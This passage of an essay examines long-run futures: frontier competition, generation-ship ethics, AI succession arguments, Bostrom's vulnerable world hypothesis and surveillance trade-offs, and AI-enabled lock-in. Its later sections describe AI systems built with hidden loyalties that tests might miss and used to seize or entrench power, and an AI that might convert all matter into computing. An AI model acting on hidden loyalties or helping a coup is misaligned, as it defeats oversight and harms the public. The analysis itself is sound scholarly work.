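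*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) described the life that would result. Colonists at the frontier spend almost nothing on luxuries and ignore what happens to an oasis after they leave. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild animals, or of most people in history who lived at subsistence level. Hanson thought they could still find value and happiness, and he declined to praise or condemn their world. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would hold well for at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

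The model does not determine how a colony is governed. A colony of enthusiastic volunteers could expand as fast as one run by force, or faster. Colonists at the frontier may be free in many ways, but they cannot slow down or stop to do something else without losing their place there.

Conditions far behind the frontier are harder to predict. In the 1998 version, colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In the later version, he added that some colonists might stop trying to catch up and settle. He assumed that conquering a developed oasis is not worth the resources it takes, so these settlers could keep theirs indefinitely. Selection at the frontier works only weakly against leaving a few settlers behind, so they could value almost anything, including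 leisure.

The selection also takes many generations. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe fast, models long-range settlement with only a few generations, which gives evolutionary pressure less chance to act. The paper notes that this model is not optimised for speed, so competition inside the civilisation might lead to different strategies.

Hanson thought the race could be prevented only for a limited time. While the economy around Earth is still growing and innovating quickly, later and more advanced ships can overtake any colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows, nobody can catch the fastest colonists, and threats or rewards from the centre no longer reach them. A civilisation that wanted rules for the frontier would need to establish them before then.

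### Three ways to stop the pressure

Assadi named three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree on such bans. Or defence could have such an advantage over attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors.

Assadi found it hard to see how humanity could escape an evolutionary future if there were no world government, coordination failed and defence was too weak. If he is right, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that coordination then fails too, times the chance that defence is then also too weak. Someone who gives each failure a 50% chance must accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, provided humanity doesn't go extinct first.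 To get below 1%, they would have to give each failure a chance of about one in five. Assadi offered no estimates himself. The chance could be higher than this calculation gives, because a world government might do nothing about competition, or might dissolve after a million years.

Coordination without a ruler sometimes works. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting positions and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. They policed the system themselves. States also limited CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, without a world government.

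Rivals who could gain by cheating are harder to hold to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources accordingly. The stronger country is now even stronger and can demand more. Assadi considered ways to make promises binding, such as deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, or jointly built robots that enforce the terms. But technology may help people deceive each other as much as it helps them cooperate. Assadi described a 2015 programming contest that asked for innocent-looking code for inspecting nuclear weapons that would secretly approve fakes. The winner's program could pass off an object containing very little fissile material as a warhead.

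These two conditions are fairly close to Bostrom's position. A world government would be a singleton, and under his broad definition, coordination strong enough to stop competition everywhere and permanently would probably be one too. Only the defensive advantage offers an alternative to a singleton, since it lets many independent societies choose how to live with nobody in charge of them all.

Distance once gave some hunter-gatherers this kind of protection. Farmers could not reach the Andaman Islands until ships improved, so the islanders kept their way of life long after farming had taken over the continents. If settled oases are easy to defend, as Hanson assumes, free societies would likewise keep the territory they had already claimed, but faster competitors would still take the rest.

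Assadi also mentions a way around this. A group could compete as hard as anyone until it was safe, and only then start living by its own values. It might lose little ground by doing so. If carrying instructions for a better society slowed a probe by one part in a billion, the probe would be only ten light years behind after travelling ten billion light years. But the group would have to keep to its plan for an extremely long time, and anyone alive during the race would have to postpone the life the race was meant to secure.

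Defensive advantage therefore seems to protect existing free societies quite well but unclaimed resources poorly. Whether a singleton is necessary depends on whether the aim is to let free people live as they like or to make the best use of everything within reach. Bostrom wanted both. For someone who wants only to let free people live as they like, a world of well-defended societies could be enough if the technology favours it, though Assadi thought it unclear whether it will.

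### Cells and persons

Life has already solved a version of the problem that Bostrom proposed a singleton to solve. Single cells competed for billions of years before some of their descendants began to live together as bodies. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells. Any of them could in principle leave more descendants by dividing faster than the others, but almost none do.

Common descent is part of the explanation. All the cells in a body come from one fertilised egg and have nearly the same genes. A liver cell leaves no lasting line of its own, but eggs or sperm carry copies of its genes to the next generation. The cells therefore have little to compete over unless a mutation makes one of them different.

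Policing stops many mutant cells. Most cells divide only when chemical signals tell them to, and they die if survival signals from their neighbours stop. Cells with damaged DNA can trigger their own destruction, and immune cells kill many that look abnormal. Cancer develops when a line of cells escapes these controls. The cells that divide fastest and are hardest to kill take over the tumour, even though they usually die with the body they destroy. Large animals have more cells that could become cancerous, and some have extra protection. Elephants carry about twenty copies of TP53, a gene that helps stop or kill damaged cells, while humans have one.

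An organisation such as a body can suppress competition among its parts for a lifetime and do things that none of them could do alone. But a body is a horrifying model for a state. It kills cells at slight signs that something is wrong with them, makes many that it soon discards, and lets almost none leave lasting descendants. This is acceptable in a body because the interests that matter are those of the person. A cell has no experiences or plans, so its death is no loss to it.

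In a society, by contrast, the individual members have interests and the society as a whole probably has none. Bostrom observed that people usually value states and corporations only as far as they serve human needs, and dissolve them without regret when they don't. People also have different aims from the start, so a government that treated every difference as a mutation would have to police everyone.

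The comparison also fails because bodies evolved their controls while competing with other bodies, and those that controlled their cells badly left fewer offspring. A singleton would have no competitors to weed out its mistakes. Assadi notes Hanson's suggestion that a world government might decay for this reason. Without rivals, a singleton could protect leisure and freedom, but it could also govern badly for a very long time.

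### A ship with no way off

People can also plan their spread, and a plan can restrict freedom even when there is no rival. A generation ship is a spacecraft so slow that the people who arrive are distant descendants of those who set out. A race like the one Hanson described would probably not favour such ships, and he expected seeds to carry information and machinery rather than a human crew. People would build a generation ship because they wanted humans to settle another star.

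Suppose a ship carries 1,000 people to the nearest star at a little under 2% of the speed of light, which takes about 250 years. If it has room and food for only 1,000, and people live to 80, it can allow between 12 and 13 births a year. If couples have three children on average, the population grows by half each generation and exceeds 3,000 within a century. If they average one and a half, only about 100 people are left when the ship arrives. A country on Earth that misjudges its birth limits can recover through trade or migration, but a ship can't. Its rulers would have to forbid some births, and if too few people wanted children, they would be tempted to require people to have them.

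The same difficulty arises with work. If the ship needs 200 people in skilled posts, and each person stays for 40 years, five posts fall vacant each year. Only 12 or 13 young people come of age each year, so about two in five must take one of these jobs, even if they would rather do something else.

The 1,000 founders can consent to all this, but the more than 3,000 people born on board never chose the mission. About 2,100 of them spend their whole lives on the ship and die before the voyage ends.

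A defender of the voyage can reply that nobody chooses where to be born, and that parents on Earth also emigrate, join strict religions and raise children in remote places. The particular children born on the ship would not have existed without it, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the launch made them worse off.

This answers the complaint that the founders harmed the children by creating them, but it doesn't show that the founders may do as they like with them. Giving a child a life worth living doesn't entitle a parent to choose the child's career or decide whether the child will have children. And unlike an emigrant's child, who can leave home as an adult, a child on the ship has no other society to go to. The founders also designed this confinement for a purpose of their own.

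How much freedom people have aboard depends largely on how much spare capacity the founders provide. A ship with room for 2,000 could start with 1,000 people and go longer without restricting births. Spare staff and better automation would let more people refuse a job. The founders could supply enough fuel for a later generation to choose a different destination, and let each generation vote on the rules. All of this adds mass and cost, so a sponsor who wanted to settle as many stars as possible on a given budget would leave it out. Waiting for a faster ship might remove the problem, because a 30-year voyage would need far fewer people who had not volunteered.

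### Fitness as the measure of good

Some people would welcome the outcomes that Bostrom feared. Pernar, in *Benevolence*, argued that natural selection provides a universal definition of goodness. He thought that people enjoy food because those ancestors who enjoyed eating survived the winter, and that moral beliefs had a similar origin. People hold whatever beliefs their time and culture gave them, and selection removes the unfit ones. He summed this up as "Good is what is left." Until that happens, in his view, the claim that one moral belief is better than another remains speculation.

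Pernar himself saw a danger in this. A self-improving AI told to "do good" might take that to mean increasing its own fitness, and turn all available matter into computing machinery. An AI told to do good to humanity might do the same to defend humanity against rival AIs from elsewhere. He therefore proposed that the AI treat each human as if they were already maximally fit. It would shelter people from selection, help those who wanted to grow, and slowly bring selection pressure back until they chose to merge with the AI. He admitted that this would not sound appealing to humans.

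Pernar's safeguards are hard to reconcile with his definition of goodness as whatever survives. He wanted the AI to minimise involuntary suffering, but under this definition suffering is bad only when it makes survival less likely. He also said that humans may be less fit than cockroaches, because cockroaches might outlive them after a nuclear war. If they did, his definition would imply that the cockroaches were better. Fitness also depends on surroundings, so a change in the weather could make an animal good or bad.

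Recent advocates of succession by AI have a stronger case. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He reasoned that no authority or consensus directs humanity as a whole, that researchers will discover how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of these successors as offspring and be proud of them. Daniel Faggella, who held a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in 2025, argues that people should aim for a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future.

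One can argue for succession without treating winning as proof of worth. Humans will not last forever in their present form, and parents do not usually want their descendants to stay exactly like them. If conscious life is what matters, insisting that it be human seems arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that a mind's material makes no fundamental moral difference. Successors might have richer lives than people do. Preventing their existence might also require permanent control over everyone able to build them, which would greatly restrict freedom.

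Bostrom answered those who think the fittest are entitled to the world's resources by imagining a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but their success would not be good. This defeats any argument that successors deserve the future because they would win it. The same objection applies to anyone who treats Sutton's forecast as a reason for approval, since an inevitable outcome can still be bad. The outcome may also be avoidable, because Sutton's first premise describes a lack of coordination that Assadi's first two conditions would change.

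The reply does not defeat Faggella's proposal, because the proposal requires successors to have value apart from their success. Someone would have to show that the successors were conscious and that their lives went well. Competition would not test for either, as the outsourced minds in Bostrom's scenario show. Even a worthy successor would have no right to dispossess the people already here. Children usually inherit after their parents have lived out their own lives, and a parent can be proud of a child without agreeing to be replaced early.

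## Surveillance against catastrophe and the risk of permanent tyranny

Competition is one reason someone might want a world authority, and preventing mass killing is another. If someone discovered a cheap and easy way to kill millions of people, a society might survive only by watching everyone closely enough to stop the first person who tried it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) worked out when this would be true.

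Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. They have not yet drawn a black one, which he credited to luck rather than careful policy.

Nuclear weapons show what Bostrom meant by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how hard a bomb would be to make. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce, and only nine states now have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagined a world in which a bomb needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear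 physics, but it couldn't explain the ban without spreading the secret. Dismissed physics students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Officials could then confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs, and a few of them would destroy cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

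- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even through acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

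Bostrom defined "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such disasters. He set the threshold below extinction because he thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

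### Which dangers call for surveillance

Bostrom distinguished four kinds of vulnerability, which need different remedies.

| Type | How devastation happens | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear weapons | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to use a destructive ability | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Global governance |
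| 2b | Very many people gain from an act that does slight harm | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | Caution, if everyone able to use the technology exercises it |

Surveillance matters most when individuals can cause mass destruction. Threats of punishment do not deter someone willing to die, so the police have to stop the attack while the attacker is still preparing it.

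Reducing the number of people who want to attack lowers the risk only a little. Bostrom estimated that halving their number might remove only 5% or 10% of the risk, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. If one attack could kill anywhere from a million people to all eight billion, with each tenfold step in between equally likely, the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation also varies over nearly four tenfold steps. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number of attacks needed lies between half the original total and the full total. That interval covers less than a third of one tenfold step, or about 8% of the range.

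Domestic surveillance does little to prevent a first strike, because the danger comes from governments that fear each other. Surveillance may even make war worse. Bostrom noted that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own populations. A world authority could order every state to dismantle its weapons, and could send its own inspectors to check.

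Pollution doesn't require constant watching either. Emissions take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The difficulty is getting enough states to adopt the rules.

An engineered disease that could kill billions after a single release would require both remedies. Every state would have to watch its people, since one careless state would endanger the rest. Bostrom compared a state that refused, even if its reason was a constitutional right to privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A country that accepted the danger to keep its freedom would impose that danger on people everywhere else, who had not chosen it.

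### The freedom tag

Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might look like. Around the neck, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If a program detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or a police unit.

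People may remove the tag only in places that other sensors already cover, which include most indoor spaces. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until investigators need to see them. People and programs watch for abuse by the officers.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of all the ways people could use such a system. He wrote that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thought the system might save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

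Bostrom's argument for surveillance and global governance is conditional. If the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, they would protect against many possible disasters, which is a reason to want them, and this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is. He regarded whether the hypothesis is true as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He did not judge whether this reason outweighs the reasons against, and he did not recommend building the surveillance system.

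The argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns, not to police opinions or ways of life, although the same cameras could record a political meeting. It does not require the authority to be legitimate. Bostrom acknowledged that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower strong enough to impose its will on everyone else would be enough.

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as a "wet blanket thrown over Enlightenment values", chiefly political liberty and technological progress.

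A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that Bostrom never offered surveillance as a cure-all and that he discussed its dangers. That is accurate, but Bostrom listed the dangers without weighing them, so his paper alone is not enough to decide whether anyone should build a surveillance system of this kind.

### False alarms

Suppose that 1,000 of the world's eight billion people are planning an attack. A screening system detects 99% of attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It finds 990 attackers and misses ten, but it also flags about eight million innocent people. Only about one in 8,000 flagged people is an attacker. False alarms far outnumber correct detections because there are about eight million innocent people for every attacker.

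Bostrom supposed that after attackers had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Jailing everyone this system flags would mean jailing about 8,000 innocent people for every plotter. To lower that number to a hundred, the system could flag only about one innocent person in 80,000.

Investigators could test the flagged people again before acting. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated, about 8,000 innocent people and 980 attackers remain flagged. A third such test leaves eight innocent people and 970 attackers. But mistakes are often related. A chemistry teacher who buys unusual supplies may look suspicious both to the program and to the officer who watches the video. Each test also clears some real attackers, so thirty have escaped after the third test, compared with ten after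 the first.

A tag that people wear all day has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the world's population each day, eight million people would get a call or a visit daily, and the average person could expect one about every three years.

The attackers who escape matter more as weapons become more destructive. If each of 1,000 attackers could destroy one city, a system that caught 99% of them would save 990 cities and lose ten. If any one attacker could kill everyone, catching 99% would be almost useless. Assuming the system catches or misses each attacker independently, its chance of catching all 1,000 would be about one in 23,000. To have a 99% chance of catching them all, it could miss only one attacker in 100,000. Officials could make the system more sensitive, but it would then flag more innocent people.

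The freedom tag might do better than a system that guesses at people's intentions, because building a weapon takes visible actions. How much better would depend on whether those actions look different from ordinary work.

Bostrom also mentioned milder versions, in which only people on a list "of heightened concern" might have to wear tags, or people under weak suspicion might only lose access to dangerous equipment. In the example, tagging the eight million people flagged would leave 99.9% of the population without tags, but drawing up the list would still require information about all eight billion.

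### Watching materials instead of people

Nuclear controls concentrate on materials. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recounts a conversation between the weapons designer Ted Taylor and the writer John McPhee about knocking down the World Trade Center. Taylor thought a crude bomb would need about a dozen kilos of plutonium oxide, some high explosive and a few things from a hardware store. Nobody knows an easy way to make the plutonium powder, so controlling it protects even against people who know the rest of the design.

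Bostrom suggested similar controls for biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. Some laboratories could check the backgrounds of their staff. Such measures burden almost nobody except the people who work with dangerous things.

Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. They also work badly if one country is lax, because an attacker can go there. Bostrom noted that the rules in biology still concentrate on samples of dangerous organisms, while information and technology have become the greater worry. A government can secure a virus much more easily than the instructions for making one.

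### Monitoring that protects privacy

Where controlling materials is not enough, surveillance systems could be designed to limit what officials learn. Bostrom discussed "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must all give permission before a surveillance system can operate. Each official sees only the information needed for a given decision, with names and other details removed where possible. For example, a DNA synthesis company might use encryption to compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, so that the government learned about an order only if it matched.

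Nielsen proposed a more ambitious goal, which he called "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today. The guarantees would rest on mathematical proofs where possible and on strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He offered no design and suspected there were other ways out of a vulnerable world.

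He did see grounds for hope. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet he thought serious abuses of such data had been surprisingly rare. Most surveillance systems have served the regimes that ran them, with little outside oversight, so he thought many better designs might be untried.

Apple is a weak precedent, though. It cannot imprison its customers, and it has to deal with courts, journalists and competitors. A world surveillance authority might have none of these checks. Encryption can limit who sees a recording, but people must still decide what counts as a catastrophic threat. Privacy protections reduce the harm from a false alarm, but they do not make one less likely. A rule that five independent bodies must agree gives little protection once one faction appoints the heads of all five.

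### Building defences first

Better defences would protect people without surveillance. Bostrom recommended slowing the development of dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, they are safer if they develop the defence before the weapon.

*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive method that would let an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Whether a method qualifies depends partly on what already exists. A disease that would kill most of one population may do little to an immune one, and missiles are less dangerous if an effective shield was built first.

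This suggests that some balls are black only if people draw them too early. But Nielsen also considered "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented. One example is a cheap way of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he thought implausible. He found it more plausible that someone could easily make self-copying machines that were hard to stop. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to suppress the research that leads to it.

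Defences also need funding. Nielsen pointed out that markets supply too little safety because much of it is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. He suggested that governments might tax AI companies for the dangers they create, much as a carbon tax charges polluters.

### A system waiting for its ruler

Bostrom doubted that a government could wait until a black ball appeared to begin surveillance. A scientist might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how to kill millions with it, which could leave only days or hours to respond. A reliable monitoring system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considered building one in advance and keeping most of it switched off.

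He called this "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler would only have to turn the key. He quoted the writer Julian Sanchez's warning about cameras in every home that officials could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there when someone less scrupulous took over.

Bostrom replied that a careful system built in calm times could lower the risk of tyranny if it prevented a worse one built in a panic. Whether it would do so depends on how likely a panic is. Suppose the careful system has a 2% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Without it, there is a 10% chance of an attack that leads to a crash surveillance programme, which would have a 30% chance of becoming one. The risk of tyranny without the careful system is then 3%, so building it makes people safer from tyranny as well as from attack. If the chance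 of such an attack is only 5%, the risk without the system falls to 1.5%, and building it makes tyranny more likely.

### Why past tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. He observed, in the extracts included in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives.

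Caplan asked whether these regimes ended early because totalitarianism cannot last or because of luck. He thought the central problem was succession, because a regime outlives its dictator only if the next leaders still believe in it. While freer countries exist, future leaders will see how people live there and may lose faith. A regime could shut out foreign influence, but it would then fall dangerously far behind its rivals.

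A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no foreign example to hide from its people and no rival to keep up with. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, and any technology that helps solve the succession problem as the main technological danger.

Bostrom made a similar point about singletons in an earlier note. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Inventions made elsewhere may reach it, and the sight of a more successful society may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would lack these correctives because no independent society would exist outside it. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one could abolish them.

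He also warned that trying to create a singleton by force could be dangerous when other powers are strong enough to resist, though trying to prevent one can also be harmful.

A tyranny would face serious obstacles to becoming permanent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that it would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government, and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. But anyone who captured a world surveillance authority would already have the reach and the tools to do much of this.

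### How AI could preserve a regime

AI could solve the succession problem because software does not age. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that artificial general intelligence would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps much longer.

One requirement is to preserve the goals themselves. A written constitution is brief, and later readers may interpret it differently. A digital mind that understands its founders' aims in detail could settle new cases as the founders would have wished. People could preserve it indefinitely by storing many copies in different places and using error correction to repair any damage.

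The institution also needs workers who will carry out those goals. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die. AI workers could be copies of a system whose loyalty the founders had already tested. Copies could check each other's decisions, and the institution could restore an earlier version of any copy that began to change. This would work only if people had learned to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people choose for them. Otherwise, the institution might preserve the wrong goals.

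Finally, outsiders must be unable to destroy the institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman thought it could survive if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. They argued only that such stability is possible.

### Seizing power with few accomplices

AI could also make it easier to seize power. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, so it can fail if enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, or even one person, might no longer need these people once AI systems could do their work.

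They described several ways it could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that were openly loyal to him rather than to the law. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its systems, which the usual tests might miss and which could then spread as the government and armed forces adopted them. Or a few people could get sole access to AI systems that were far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design and hacking.

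Surveillance would make all of these more dangerous, since a plotter with access to everyone's conversations could find potential opponents before they found each other. Splitting access among several parties would help, but the split would have to cover both the recordings and the AI systems that run the surveillance.

A ruler with an AI police force and a robot workforce would depend less on the public's consent and labour. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom treated rulers who kill much of their own populations as a possible vulnerability in itself. He thought these technologies might remove some of the current restraints on such rulers, but might also give them less reason to kill. A ruler nobody could overthrow would not need to kill people to stay in power, and robots could make society rich enough to give everyone a high standard of living at little cost. People might then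 live comfortably for as long as the ruler wanted them to.

### Comparing the two risks

Surveillance that prevents a catastrophe may lead to permanent tyranny, so comparing the two risks requires an estimate of each. A break-even calculation then gives the highest acceptable risk of tyranny, but Bostrom's definition of devastation complicates this calculation because it includes many disasters that are not permanent.

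Suppose universal surveillance would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10% to 2%. If every such disaster meant extinction, and permanent tyranny would be just as bad, surveillance would be worthwhile as long as it added less than eight percentage points to the risk of tyranny. If civilisation would recover from nine in ten of these disasters, the limit would fall to 0.8 points. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would accept a larger increase, because a disaster that killed 15% of the population would kill 1.2 billion people even if civilisation later recovered.

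In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan guessed that there is a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. The figure is a total for the next thousand years, so it doesn't show how much any particular surveillance system would add to the risk of tyranny. But he worried that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government that then turned totalitarian.

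The evidence that a black ball exists is indirect. Bostrom noted that the cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so some people would probably use one. Experts also sometimes miss a danger. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

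Nielsen argued that simple recipes for disaster could exist even though nature has not produced one by now, because nature searches blindly, while a person who understands the chemistry can look in the right place. He also doubted that anyone could test the hypothesis in the usual way, since it concerns every technology people might ever invent.

The evidence about permanent tyranny has a similar gap, because no world state has ever existed. The regimes Caplan described all had foreign rivals and mortal leaders, and they relied on many human helpers. Their short lives are therefore weak evidence about how long a world state with AI officials and no rivals would last.

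People can learn more from smaller systems. They can measure how often a programme that screens DNA orders raises false alarms, and courts can check whether officials stay within the law. Bostrom suggested that it might be prudent to begin with such limited measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely, although he warned that they would cover only some of the dangers.

Starting with targeted controls also reduces the benefit of adding universal surveillance. Suppose targeted controls cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 5% and add almost nothing to the risk of tyranny. Universal surveillance would then cut the chance of devastation by only three more percentage points, to 2%, but would still carry its full risk of tyranny. If half of such disasters would be permanent, and tyranny would be as bad as extinction, universal surveillance would do more harm than good once it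 raised the risk of tyranny by more than 1.5 points.

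## Whether free or controlled societies last longer

The calculations about trading freedom for survival were based on the assumption that control makes a civilisation safer. Many liberals argue instead that a free society will tend to outlast a controlled one, because a government that silences people loses its best way of finding out that something has gone wrong. If they are right, even a ruler who cared only about the civilisation's survival would have a reason to allow freedom.

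### How freedom could help

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody is infallible, so anyone who suppresses an opinion may be suppressing the truth. Even a mistaken opinion may be partly right, and people who never have to defend their beliefs forget the reasons for them. Mill also wanted people to try different ways of life, since nobody knows in advance which will turn out well.

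Variety also spreads risk. Suppose ten valleys each grow a different crop, and each crop fails one year in ten, independently of the others. All ten will fail together about once in ten billion years. If the government makes every valley grow a single, more reliable crop that fails one year in twenty, the average harvest improves, but everyone goes hungry about once every twenty years.

Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that we should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers do limited damage, rather than who should rule. His answer was to make it possible to dismiss rulers without bloodshed. Suppose that one ruler in five is a disaster. If every ruler stays for 30 years, the country spends a fifth of its time under disastrous ones. If voters remove the disasters after four years and keep the others for eight, that share falls to a ninth, and each disastrous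 ruler has four years to do harm instead of 30.

### How discipline could help

People in a free society can know what is wrong and still do nothing about it, because each waits for the others to act. Suppose the 50 members of a commune share everything equally. A member who works an extra hour and produces $10 worth of food gets 20 cents of it. He may prefer to rest, and if everyone does the same, the commune fails, even though they would all rather have worked than lost it. This problem, called free-riding, also affects armies, tax systems and vaccination campaigns.

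A group can deter freeloaders by watching its members and punishing the idle, or by making it hard to join. In *My Spiritual Journey Part 5*, the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a painful initiation ceremony, which nobody would endure without meaning to stay. If life in a commune is worth $2,000 a year to a newcomer, and joining costs the equivalent of $10,000, joining is worthwhile only for someone who stays more than five years. That would put off someone who only wants a warm bed for the winter.

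Freedom and discipline could both help a society survive. Which one it needs more depends on whether it is more likely to collapse because nobody pointed out its mistakes or because people failed to cooperate.

### Regimes, cultures and populations

The answer also depends on whether a regime, a culture or a population has to survive. The Ming regime ended when the Qing replaced it as rulers of China in 1644, but most of Chinese culture continued, and the population recovered from the wars and grew. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, have kept their religion going in America since the 1770s, but their numbers have fallen from several thousand to a handful.

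A government can easily confuse its own survival with its people's. Rulers who say that the nation is in danger may mean that they themselves are. Even if controlled regimes last a long time, control may not keep their people alive, and free governments may be easy to overthrow even if free countries feed their people.

### Romania's abortion ban

Romania tried to enlarge its population by force. By the mid-1960s Romanian women were having 1.1 million abortions a year, partly because the government restricted modern contraceptives. In October 1966 Romania's new leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, issued Decree 770, which banned most abortions. Doctors could still perform one if the woman was over 45, had four children, had become pregnant through rape or incest, or was in danger of dying, or if the fetus had a congenital defect.

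Horga, Gerdts and Potts, in *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, give the following figures:

| Period | Average births per woman |
|---|---|
| Just before the ban | 1.9 |
| 1967–68 | 3.6 |
| 1970 | 2.9 |
| 1980–84 | 2.2 |
| 1985–89 | about 2.3 |
| 1990, after repeal | 1.8 |
| 1993–94 | 1.4 |

Fertility nearly doubled, then fell as women found illegal contraceptives and abortions. By the early 1980s, more than four-fifths of the increase had disappeared.

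Maternal deaths in Romania rose from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, when unsafe abortions caused 147 of the 169. Deaths from other complications of pregnancy fell over the same period, so the abortion ban accounts for the whole increase. A new government repealed the ban within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989, and a year later the maternal death rate had halved.

Parents also abandoned children they could not support. An article from the University of Melbourne's student union (UMSU, 2017) gives an estimate of 100,000 abandoned children in state orphanages, where journalists in 1990 found them starving and neglected. The article is a secondary source, so its figure is best treated as rough.

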